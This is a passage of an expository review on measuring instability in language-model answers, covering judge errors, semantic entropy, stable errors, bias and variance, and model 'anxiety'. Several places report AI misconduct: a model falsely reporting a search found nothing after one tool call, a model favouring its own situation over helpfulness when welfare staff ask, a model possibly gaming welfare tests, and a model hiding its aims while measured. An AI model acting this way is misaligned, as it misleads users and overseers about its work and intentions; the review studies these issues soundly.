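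To support a claim about questions in general, a researcher must resample whole questions, keeping all the runs of each question together. Suppose a model answers 50 questions ten times each, always correctly on half of them and never on the rest. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, but the repeated answers add no information in this case, so the correct figure, based on 50 questions, is 7.1 points. Paraphrases of one question should be resampled together for the same reason. When several models answer the same questions, the researcher should score every model on the same resampled set, so that no model benefits from an easier draw.

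### Correcting for a judge's errors

Adding runs and questions doesn't remove a model judge's errors, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on all of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are estimated by comparing its labels with people's. For contradictions, sensitivity is the share of real contradictions that the judge reports, and specificity is the share of pairs without a contradiction that it labels correctly.

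Suppose 40 of 1,000 pairs really contain a contradiction, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It reports 32 of the 40. It also reports 5% of the other 960, which adds 48 false alarms. The observed rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%, twice the true rate. To work backwards from the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

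In this example, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 0.04, or 4%. The correction applies only to the overall rate, so it can't show which 48 of the 80 reports are false.

When contradictions are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. The observed 8% would imply a true rate of 6.5% if the specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.95, and 1.4% if it were 0.93. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty in both sensitivity and specificity when they calculate an interval. If people had labelled 100 pairs with a contradiction and 200 without, a simple version of their formula would give an interval from 0 to about 8.5% for the example. Labelling 2,000 pairs without a contradiction instead of 200 would narrow the interval to about 1.4% to 6.6%, but labelling more contradictions would hardly help. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small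 pilot set first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero. The judge then reports contradictions equally often whether or not they exist, and no formula can recover the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the corrected rate becomes unstable as the sum approaches 1. It also notes that using one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. That assumption is doubtful if one model writes plainly and another heavily qualifies its claims, so a careful comparison includes human labels for each model's outputs.

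### How often judges disagree with themselves

A judge can also label the same text differently on two runs, as Larsen's did with some identical replies. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same texts three times with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

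Chance matters because a judge that almost always uses one label will usually give the same label twice, whatever the input. If it assigned "contradiction" to a random 5% of pairs in each run, two runs would still match on 90.5% of them. An agreement rate of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance, and alpha would be just below 0.

| Judge | Does the summary fit the article? | Which of two conversations is better? |
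|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of the judges reached 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

On the summaries, taking the majority of three labels raised the judges' agreement with human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that turning off random sampling (temperature 0) reduced agreement by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run. That reduction is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so the evidence for majority voting is stronger than the evidence against temperature 0. A team that adopts majority voting has to measure sensitivity and specificity again, because majority labels contain different errors from single labels.

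Self-disagreement also varies by question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges reversed about 14% of their verdicts on average over 29 questions. They reversed no verdicts on many of the questions, but one judge reversed 56% of its verdicts on a reasoning task.

Much of a judge's inconsistency cancels out in a total, as it does with test scores. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that repeating an unchanged judging procedure moved the overall score by about one point but changed a fifth of the individual verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), ten repeats with the main judge never changed whether a model beat the baseline, although two nearly tied models swapped places in four of the ten. A judge this inconsistent may be adequate for ranking models whose scores are far apart, but not for deciding whether a particular answer contains a contradiction.

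### An audit of one study's conclusions

Even with good statistics, a conclusion can depend on choices that nobody wrote down. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from an audit of Sarkar's own study. Eight open models had each read a set of prompts and listed the rules and conditions in them, two to five times per prompt. Sarkar measured agreement between two lists as the number of items they shared divided by the number of different items in both. The models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, which gave a neat ranking.

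Sarkar then checked seven claims and assumptions from the study. Only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model held up, remaining true in 99% of resamples of the prompts. The top two models each kept their places in only 68% of resamples, and the apparent winner had completed only three prompts. The middle four kept their places in 27% to 48%.

Other results depended on how Sarkar analysed the data. Some prompts had been through more than one round of testing, so the study needed a rule for choosing which round to use. Switching between two reasonable rules changed the results of four of the eight models and moved the share of model and prompt combinations with perfect agreement from 27.6% to 20.5%. In another analysis, the documentation described a tolerance of 5%, but the software applied one of 0.05 items. Depending on the tolerance, 80 or 50 of 98 combinations counted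 as having settled after a few runs.

Sarkar also withdrew a claim that two companies' models were inaccessible. The testing software timed out after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure, so the models may just have been slow.

About ten weeks after the original measurements, Sarkar tried to query the models again. The provider had withdrawn four of the eight, including the two at the top of the ranking, so nobody could rerun the study as designed. The audit was possible only because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs to reanalyse.

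Rankings of eight models on about twenty prompts are common, and the audit, in which one claim out of seven survived, shows how little of such a ranking may be reliable. That result isn't an estimate of how often evaluations fail, because it comes from a single small study of an unusual task, and some of the failures were software faults rather than statistical ones.

### Models that change behind the same name

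Requests to a withdrawn model return an error, but users may not notice when a provider replaces a model under the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, over more than four months. The researchers looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities of a single token and concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread, even for models whose weights are public. They couldn't confirm most of these changes from outside. When they asked two of the providers, both declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

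Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, but researchers can also detect a change from ordinary answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely, because even a tiny change to the model alters how often each one appears. The researchers tested this method on 131 endpoints and put its cost at a thirtieth of that of other methods. After a change, however, the ties may occur on different prompts, which the researcher then has to find. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for every model.

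A smaller project can include a few fixed prompts in every session and check whether the answers vary by more than their usual noise floor. Alternating between an experiment's two conditions also helps. If a researcher runs all the original questions on Monday and all the reworded ones on Thursday, a change to the system on Wednesday will look like an effect of the wording.

### What a report has to state

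Another team can repeat a measurement, or at least check it after the model has gone, if the report includes:

- the property measured, the unit, the formula and any threshold, such as the similarity at which two themes count as the same;
- the full prompts, including the system prompt, and how the researchers chose the questions;
- the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the first and last runs, and all settings, including caching, output limits and timeouts;
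- the number of questions, the number of runs of each, and how many runs failed and how the analysis treated them;
- the noise floor for the same property and unit;
- the judge's version, instructions and settings, its sensitivity and specificity with the number of human labels behind each, and how often it changes its own labels;
- an interval for every rate, with a note of whether the researchers resampled runs or questions;
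- the analysis choices that could have gone another way, with the result under each alternative;
- the raw output of every run.

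## What instability says about errors

Even a carefully measured rate of instability doesn't show whether a model's answers are right. A more stable model isn't necessarily more accurate. In the legal tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more stable than GPT-4o but matched the courts no more often. Still, when a model's answer to a particular question changes, that may be a sign of error on that question, and a user could act on it without knowing the right answer.

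Instability and error are linked partly by arithmetic. If a question has one right answer and a model splits 60–40 between two answers, at most 60% of its runs can be right. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the model's more common answer is right, or how many errors are the same on every run.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy is easy to calculate for multiple-choice letters, but open answers have to be grouped by meaning first. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of doing this to catch what it calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a different one.

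In this method, the model first answers the question several times at a temperature above 0. A classifier or another language model then compares the answers, with the question attached, and puts two in the same group only if each implies the other. Finally, the researcher calculates entropy from each group's share of the answers.

Suppose a model gives five answers when asked where a composer was born: "Porto", "She was born in Porto", "Her birthplace was Porto", "Lisbon" and "She was born in Lisbon". Grouped by meaning, the answers have shares of 0.6 for Porto and 0.4 for Lisbon, so semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give ln 5, or 1.61, the highest possible value for five answers.

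An open question has no fixed list of options, so *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of error detection methods, normalises by the logarithm of the number of samples. In the example, that gives 0.67/1.61, or 0.42. The result depends on how many samples the researcher takes, so an even split between two answers scores 0.50 with four samples and 0.30 with ten.

Farquhar and colleagues took ten samples per question and tested whether high entropy predicted a wrong answer. They scored the method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true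 scored 0.698.

These models date from 2023. Some of the questions came with reference passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few errors with the passages.

The grouping step can cause false alarms. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in some runs and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

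Longer texts need another step, because a model asked to write the same biography twice may describe the person's family in one run and her career in the next. Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured entropy over the answers. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

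### SelfCheckGPT and later comparisons

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), an earlier method, also samples several responses but doesn't group them. It scores how well the original response agrees with the others, using shared words, embedding similarity or an entailment classifier's probability of contradiction. Sampled confidence, used earlier to check hedges, works similarly. In the composer example, either method would give a response that says Lisbon a worse score than one that says Porto, whereas semantic entropy gives the question a single score whichever answer the user receives.

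Later results for both methods vary widely. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.595 and the best approximation of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579, compared with 0.825 for a new method that combines 31 signals. The new method's developers ran that comparison, so the older methods may not have performed as well as they could. But in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.61 on another with the same small Llama model.

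*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) reports a score of up to 0.887 for a version that also rewords the question and groups the answers more carefully. Most of the improvement came from the grouping and only a little from the rewording. Such gains may be unusual. According to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), recent surveys argue that detection has become only slightly more accurate despite the many new methods.

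### Answer instability as a warning sign

For short answers, a program can compare the answers directly instead of grouping them by meaning. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a strict requirement, such as writing a sentence without any digits. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each responded to every prompt five times at temperature 0.7. For each set of five answers, the researchers calculated the entropy and graded the most common answer. The method needs correct answers, or labels, only when someone is testing it.

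All five answers agreed on 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and the agreed answer was wrong for 40 of them (9.5%). For the other 99 combinations, the most common answer was wrong 61 times (61.6%). Any disagreement was therefore a strong sign of error, but about two fifths of all the errors occurred where the five answers agreed.

The accuracy reported at different cut-offs allows a rough split of the 99 unstable cases. In 69 of them, four runs agreed and one didn't, and the majority answer was right a little less than half the time. In the other 30, the runs disagreed more, and the majority answer was right about one time in five.

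The AUROC was 0.963 on instructions with strict requirements, compared with 0.680 on mathematics and 0.656 on multiple choice. The first figure makes the method look better than it is on ordinary questions. For the instructions, the program recorded only whether each response met the requirement, which is the same as whether it was correct. A developer with such a program could reject the failures without measuring instability.

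With an AUROC that high, at most two of the models' 30 errors on the instructions can have been stable, because a stable error can at best tie with a right answer on instability. At least 38 of the 71 errors on mathematics and multiple choice, more than half, must therefore have been identical in all five runs. A user checking for instability would have had no warning of these errors, which were on the questions where a warning is most needed.

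Two of the paper's other conclusions are weaker than they seem. Arana and colleagues found that semantic entropy did no better than their measure, but they grouped answers by exact match for both, which makes the two measures almost identical. They also report that the choice of cut-off hardly matters below 0.5. With five runs this must be true, because the lowest entropy above zero comes from a 4–1 split and is just over 0.5.

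They also asked the models again with an instruction to reason step by step. Doing this only for unstable prompts raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%, and doing it for every prompt raised accuracy to 100%. These totals imply that the second attempt corrected every error, including all 20 that GPT-4o mini made on multiple-choice questions. A result that good needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

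### Stability when the question is reworded

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick) counts only disagreement between a model's answers to paraphrases as hallucination. Its title follows from that definition rather than from a finding about errors. A wrong answer that the model gives to every paraphrase is an ordinary error in their terms.

The main result is that a small Qwen model's agreement with itself rose from 23.8% to 55.9% after compression, which removed about a third of its parameters and retrained it to imitate a larger model. Removing more parameters lowered agreement, to 46.4% with 46% removed and 51.4% with 62% removed.

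The same compressed model did much less well on two named sets of questions, where agreement rose by only 2 points on arithmetic and fell by about 21 points on facts. So the compressed model that settled on the sun as the largest planet was more stable on that question but much less stable on factual questions overall. The main comparison also pairs agreement with a measure of how well the model predicts text rather than with accuracy, so it can't show whether the unstable answers were more often wrong. Flouro and Chadwick work at SparseTech, the company developing the compression method, and describe it as patent pending.

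### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied stable errors, in which a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. They compared Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. The share of errors that repetition can't reveal therefore grew with size. If the same is true of today's much larger models, instability reveals a smaller share of their errors than it did for the models in most of these studies.

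Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting each kind of error. The ranges below cover four models and both sets of questions:

| Method | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
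| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the stable errors, because the researchers had selected errors that didn't vary. Some correct answers do vary, so the stable errors could even look more trustworthy than those answers, which is how a score can fall below 0.5. The next two rows are better evidence that stable errors are hard to detect, since those methods don't compare repeated answers and still did worse.

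The difference between the two columns could also explain why later tests of semantic entropy disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on stable ones. Its AUROC would be about 0.80 on a test where a fifth of the errors were stable, and about 0.67 where half were.

Asking a different model can reveal some of the errors that repetition misses. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. Llama was five times as large, though, so the low figure may reflect its broader knowledge. When Tan and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-7B with different second models, a large one from the same family raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.869, while a small one from another family raised it only to 0.845. A second model would also miss an error if both models had learned the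 same popular misconception.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into a consistent part, called bias, and a part that varies between attempts, called variance. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose a model gets a yes/no question wrong in 40% of runs, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. The average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The average squared error is therefore 0.40, and variance accounts for 60% of it.

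| Runs that are wrong | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Varying share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

A model with a high varying share isn't necessarily erratic overall. Nearly all of the error in the bottom row varies, but only because the total error is so small.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this share, which they call error-incoherence, to predict how more capable AI systems will fail. They reason that errors will be mostly bias if a system consistently pursues the wrong goal and mostly variance if it fails unpredictably. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. In the general knowledge and science tests,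 each run had different solved examples in the prompt, so the variance in those tests comes from changes in the prompt as well as random sampling.

#### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found that the varying share of the error rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting where they could measure it. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. The longer half of the runs had a clearly higher varying share than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same.

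*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) objects that this could be a property of the questions. For any model, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them.

When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, the varying share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is another reason to think that an unusually long run may be a sign that the model is having trouble rather than the cause of it. If so, length would still be useful as a warning, but cutting the reasoning short wouldn't make the answers more reliable.

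#### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on all questions. The share of those errors that varied fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. The result on easy questions fits what Tan and colleagues found on trivia and science questions, where more of the remaining errors were stable in larger models. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance.

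RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper emphasised the exceptions, because in most of the experiments the varying share fell or stayed the same as models grew. He also objects to the word "incoherence", since a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that two of the three kinds of evidence on size showed a rise, and that greater intelligence at least doesn't reliably make errors more consistent. Another agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised abstract accurately says that the effect of size depends on the experiment.

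What the measure shows about dangerous behaviour is still disputed. RobertM notes that a model which hides its aims could look harmless for as long as researchers are measuring it. The author answers that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. That is true only if the test includes a situation in which the model acts on its aims. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) adds that the varying share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies, so a developer can't tell what to fix from a high figure alone.

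### When majority voting helps

Majority voting helps when the right answer is the one the model gives most often. For a question with two possible answers and independent runs, the chance that the vote is right is:

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | >99% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote across runs with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. But if the model gives a particular wrong answer most often, more runs make that answer more likely to win. If a model is right 80% of the time on half of a test's questions and 20% of the time on the rest, voting makes its answers much more stable but leaves its average score at 50%.

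Voting can therefore make an intermittent error more consistent. At 40% accuracy, single runs disagree often enough for a user to notice a problem, but a vote over 25 runs would give the same wrong answer about 85% of the time. A developer who uses voting should keep the individual answers and show how divided they were.

Hägele and colleagues tested a related method, averaging the probabilities that o4-mini gave to each option across several runs. The variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, so averaging ten runs left about a tenth of it, while the bias stayed the same. In the yes/no example, averaging ten runs would reduce the error from 0.40 to about 0.18, and more runs could not bring it below 0.16. Neither averaging nor voting can reduce an error that every run shares, because that error is all bias.

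Both methods also require attempts that don't affect each other, which an agent often can't provide. If an agent has refunded the wrong customer or deleted a file, a majority vote that includes four later, correct runs won't undo the action. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about actions in the world, where it is usually impossible to restore the starting conditions for another attempt. A developer can have several runs propose the next action and carry out only the most common proposal, but this multiplies the compute needed for every step, and the agent will still make the wrong refund if most of the runs propose it.

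## Replacing the judgement that a model seems anxious

Few users can ask a question many times to see whether the answer stays the same, so they often judge a model by its tone. A model that apologises in every message, or hurries to finish, may seem anxious, and its user may trust its answers less. This impression combines several properties, only some of which are forms of instability.

Even close observers can form opposite impressions of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes it as apparently the "most psychologically settled" model the company had trained. It also reports that a clinical psychiatrist, after about 20 hours of sessions with an early version, named curiosity and anxiety as the model's main emotional states. The psychiatrist also wrote 400 prompts to provoke psychological defences such as denial, plus 75 control prompts. A model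 judge labelled 2% of Mythos Preview's responses and 15% of Claude Opus 4's as showing a defence. Other researchers can repeat this comparison even if they doubt the theory behind the prompts, whereas they cannot repeat the psychiatrist's sessions.

### What to count instead

| What the observer noticed | What to count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Wavering between answers | Share of runs that depart from the usual answer, or the flip rate if the user objected | The noise floor, or a request to answer again with no objection |
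| Tentative wording | Hedges and boosters per 100 words | The same questions in a neutral conversation, with sampled confidence |
| Repeated apology | Apologies per reply | Replies to justified and unjustified complaints |
| Despair or self-criticism | Share of replies above a fixed score on a written scale | The same turn of a conversation without rejections |
| Rushing to finish | Share of runs that end with required steps undone and room to continue | The same tasks with a larger apparent limit |
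| Misjudging the space left | The model's estimate of the tokens left, minus the true number | Repeated runs at the same point in the task |
| Returning to a rejected answer | Share of responses in which the model rejects an answer and then writes it again | Another version of the model on the same tasks |

These counts can vary independently. A model might apologise constantly while giving the same right answer every time, or change its answer without expressing any doubt. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, so a calm tone isn't evidence that a model is sure of its answer.

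The comparison matters especially for apologies, because some are deserved. An apology is ordinary politeness when a user rejects a wrong answer, but if the user rejects "Paris" as the capital of France, apologising concedes a mistake that the model didn't make. Suppose a model apologises in 60% of replies to justified complaints and 55% of replies to unjustified ones. A pooled rate would show only that the model often apologises when users complain. Reporting the two rates separately shows that whether the complaint is justified makes little difference.

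### A coding agent near the end of its context window

A context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a problem it calls "context anxiety" in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated that it was near the end of its window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

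Cognition gives no rate for either behaviour, but a researcher could measure both. She could define the first, an early ending, as a run in which the agent stops or declares the task finished with a required step undone and at least a quarter of the context window free. If she lists the required steps beforehand, nobody has to judge whether the work looks rushed.

Cognition's remedy suggests a better test than comparing long sessions with short ones. Long sessions may contain harder tasks, and a model may work less well with any long text, whatever limit it expects. Cognition turned on a version with a window of 1 million tokens but let the agent use only 200,000, and the shortcuts went away. The agent had no more usable room than before, but the apparent limit was five times as far away.

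A full test would vary the apparent limit and the amount of text separately. Suppose it gave these rates of early ending:

| Text already in the window | Apparent limit of 200,000 tokens | Apparent limit of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 5% | 5% |
| 120,000 tokens | 30% | 12% |

The extra text raises the rate by 7 points even when the apparent limit is far away. Bringing the limit closer adds another 18 points, and only this second increase supports Cognition's explanation.

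To measure how far a model misjudges its remaining space, the researcher asks it for an estimate at a fixed point in the task and subtracts the true number of tokens. If 80,000 tokens remain and the model estimates 52,000, 52,500 and 53,000 in three runs, its average error is −27,500 tokens, with a standard deviation of only 500. The error is almost entirely bias, so the estimates would score very well on a measure of instability. An estimate stated to the nearest token may still not be repeatable, since a model that reports 52,417 tokens in one run might report 31,908 in the next.

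"Rushing" is also too broad a term for what Cognition saw. Near the limit, the model committed to fixes more readily, but it became more cautious about running several operations at once and wrote more notes to itself. Cognition suspects that training taught the model to track how many tokens its actions would use. That could explain much of the pattern without reference to anxiety.

Giving a model the true number of tokens left may not prevent early endings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a run where a user asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base. The model made one tool call, reported that no relevant papers existed and stopped, although a counter in its context showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. Its text didn't mention a budget, but a tool that turns the model's internal activity into written descriptions produced references to a budget running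 out. Anthropic suggests that a mistaken association with a shrinking budget partly caused the early stop. That explanation depends on the tool, which Anthropic cautions elsewhere can invent details, but anyone can confirm the early ending from the transcript.

### Frustration under repeated rejection

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measured how much frustration nine models expressed when a user kept rejecting their answers. Each conversation began with an unsolvable number puzzle, a factual question, a request for an opinion or a real user's message. The rejection was usually a neutral "No, that's not right. Try again." Each model produced 4,000 responses at temperature 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response from 0 to 10.

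On this scale, an apology for repeatedly failing to find the solution scores 1 or 2, and an incoherent breakdown scores 9 or 10. So a model could apologise after every rejection and still score well below 5, the researchers' threshold for high frustration.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reached that threshold in over 70% of its eight-turn conversations. The rate was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer versions may behave differently.

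The 70% is the share of conversations that reached the threshold, and longer conversations have more chances to reach it. Extra chances don't fully explain Gemma's result, however, because its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

To check the judge, Soligo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score 260 of the responses again. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, and 78% were within one point of each other. This agreement is good enough to distinguish Gemma from models that almost never express frustration. But, as with similarity scores, a high correlation doesn't show that both judges would place the same responses above the threshold. The two judges could also share a mistake, which only ratings from people would reveal.

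A word list would use fewer resources than a judge but would have to suit each model family. "Struggling" and "breath" were unusually common in Gemma's most frustrated replies, as was "unacceptable" in Gemini's. The strongest words in Claude's were "ugh" and "argh". A list built from Gemma's frustrated replies would miss much of Gemini's self-criticism.

The frustration score also does not measure whether the answers were stable. Researchers could calculate a flip rate from the same conversations, but only for the questions with known answers, because the model ought to change its answer on an impossible puzzle.

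#### Retraining Gemma

Soligo and colleagues traced Gemma's frustration partly to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They had several models continue the same partly written replies to number puzzles. When the openings were neutral, 6% of continuations from the finished version of Gemma showed high frustration, compared with 2% from the version before post-training. None of the continuations from the finished versions of Qwen and OLMo, two other open models, showed high frustration.

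Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and adding encouragement to each rejection cut its average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Training it on 650 calm replies didn't help.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. They gave Gemma 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same puzzle. The average share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement extended to ordinary questions that the training hadn't covered. Gemma's results on mathematics and reasoning tests didn't get worse.

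Since the researchers had chosen the pairs by frustration score, Gemma might have learned to avoid whatever raised the score. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because Gemma also improved after the retraining on a separate test, in which a model tried to provoke negative emotions in open conversation and a different judge scored the results. But the retrained model was poor at recovering when it had to continue text that already expressed extreme frustration, and 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

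### Questionnaires written for people

Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave language models questionnaires that measure anxiety in people. A person rates statements about worry or tension, and the ratings combine into a score. If a model's score rises after the model reads an upsetting story, the story may have caused the rise, but only if the score would otherwise have stayed the same.

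That condition may not hold. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to more than two dozen models and shuffled the questions into 250 different orders. The models rated one statement at a time, with their earlier ratings left in the conversation. Although the temperature was 0, the ratings changed with the order. Larger models' ratings varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

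A standard deviation of 0.3 is modest for a single statement. A model that answers 2 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the other has that much variation. Its effect on a total score depends on whether the ratings shift together. If a questionnaire has 20 statements and their ratings vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If they all rise and fall together, it is 6 points. A five-point rise after an upsetting story would be unusual in the first case but ordinary in the second.

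Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the statements to suit a language model, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the ratings varied about as much as before. Letting models reason before they answered generally made the ratings vary more, even though most models then gave a higher probability to the rating they chose. The researchers explain that a model produces different justifications in different runs, which lead it to different conclusions.

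The questionnaires covered broad personality traits, including neuroticism, rather than anxiety, so these results don't give a margin of error for an anxiety score. But they do show that an anxiety study needs to shuffle the statements both before and after the upsetting story, and to include a neutral story of the same length.

A model's self-reports can vary little under rewording and still be unreliable, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show. The model had to choose between improving its own situation and being slightly more helpful to a user. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and only 8% of the answers differed from the model's usual one. But the model chose the improvement 59% of the time under a neutral introduction and 83% when the question came from "the Anthropic model welfare team". Testing with only one introduction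 would have missed this difference.

Scores can also improve because a model has learned how to answer the questions. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi objects to that model's reassuring welfare results on the grounds that it seems better at giving the right answers to test questions. A researcher can't distinguish this from a real change with a questionnaire alone, and would need to check whether the model's behaviour on other tasks had changed too.

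### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's system cards also describe answer thrashing, in which a model's reasoning settles on one word or number but the model writes a different one. The model recognises the mistake, tries again and repeats it, often with expressions of anger or distress. A researcher can identify the repeated wrong answer without judging the model's tone.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in around one in 10,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview's training, about 70% less often than in the training of Claude Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of roughly one in 3,000 for the older model. At Mythos Preview's rate, someone would have to read about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about how common the behaviour is from a few vivid examples.

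The count also helped Anthropic revise its explanation of the thrashing. Anthropic had attributed it to incorrectly labelled answers in the training data, but then found it on other things, such as variable names in code. It now suspects that the model had memorised certain sequences. A developer who saw only distress might have tried to make the model calmer without addressing this suspected cause.

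Thrashing happens within a single response, so it doesn't necessarily make the final answer unstable. In most cases the model recovered and gave the right output, so ten such runs could agree completely. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer. Measuring agreement between runs would detect some of these failures but miss thrashing that led to a correct answer. The estimate also applies only to training, and Anthropic doesn't expect the behaviour at an appreciable level in real use.

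### Measuring distress and instability together

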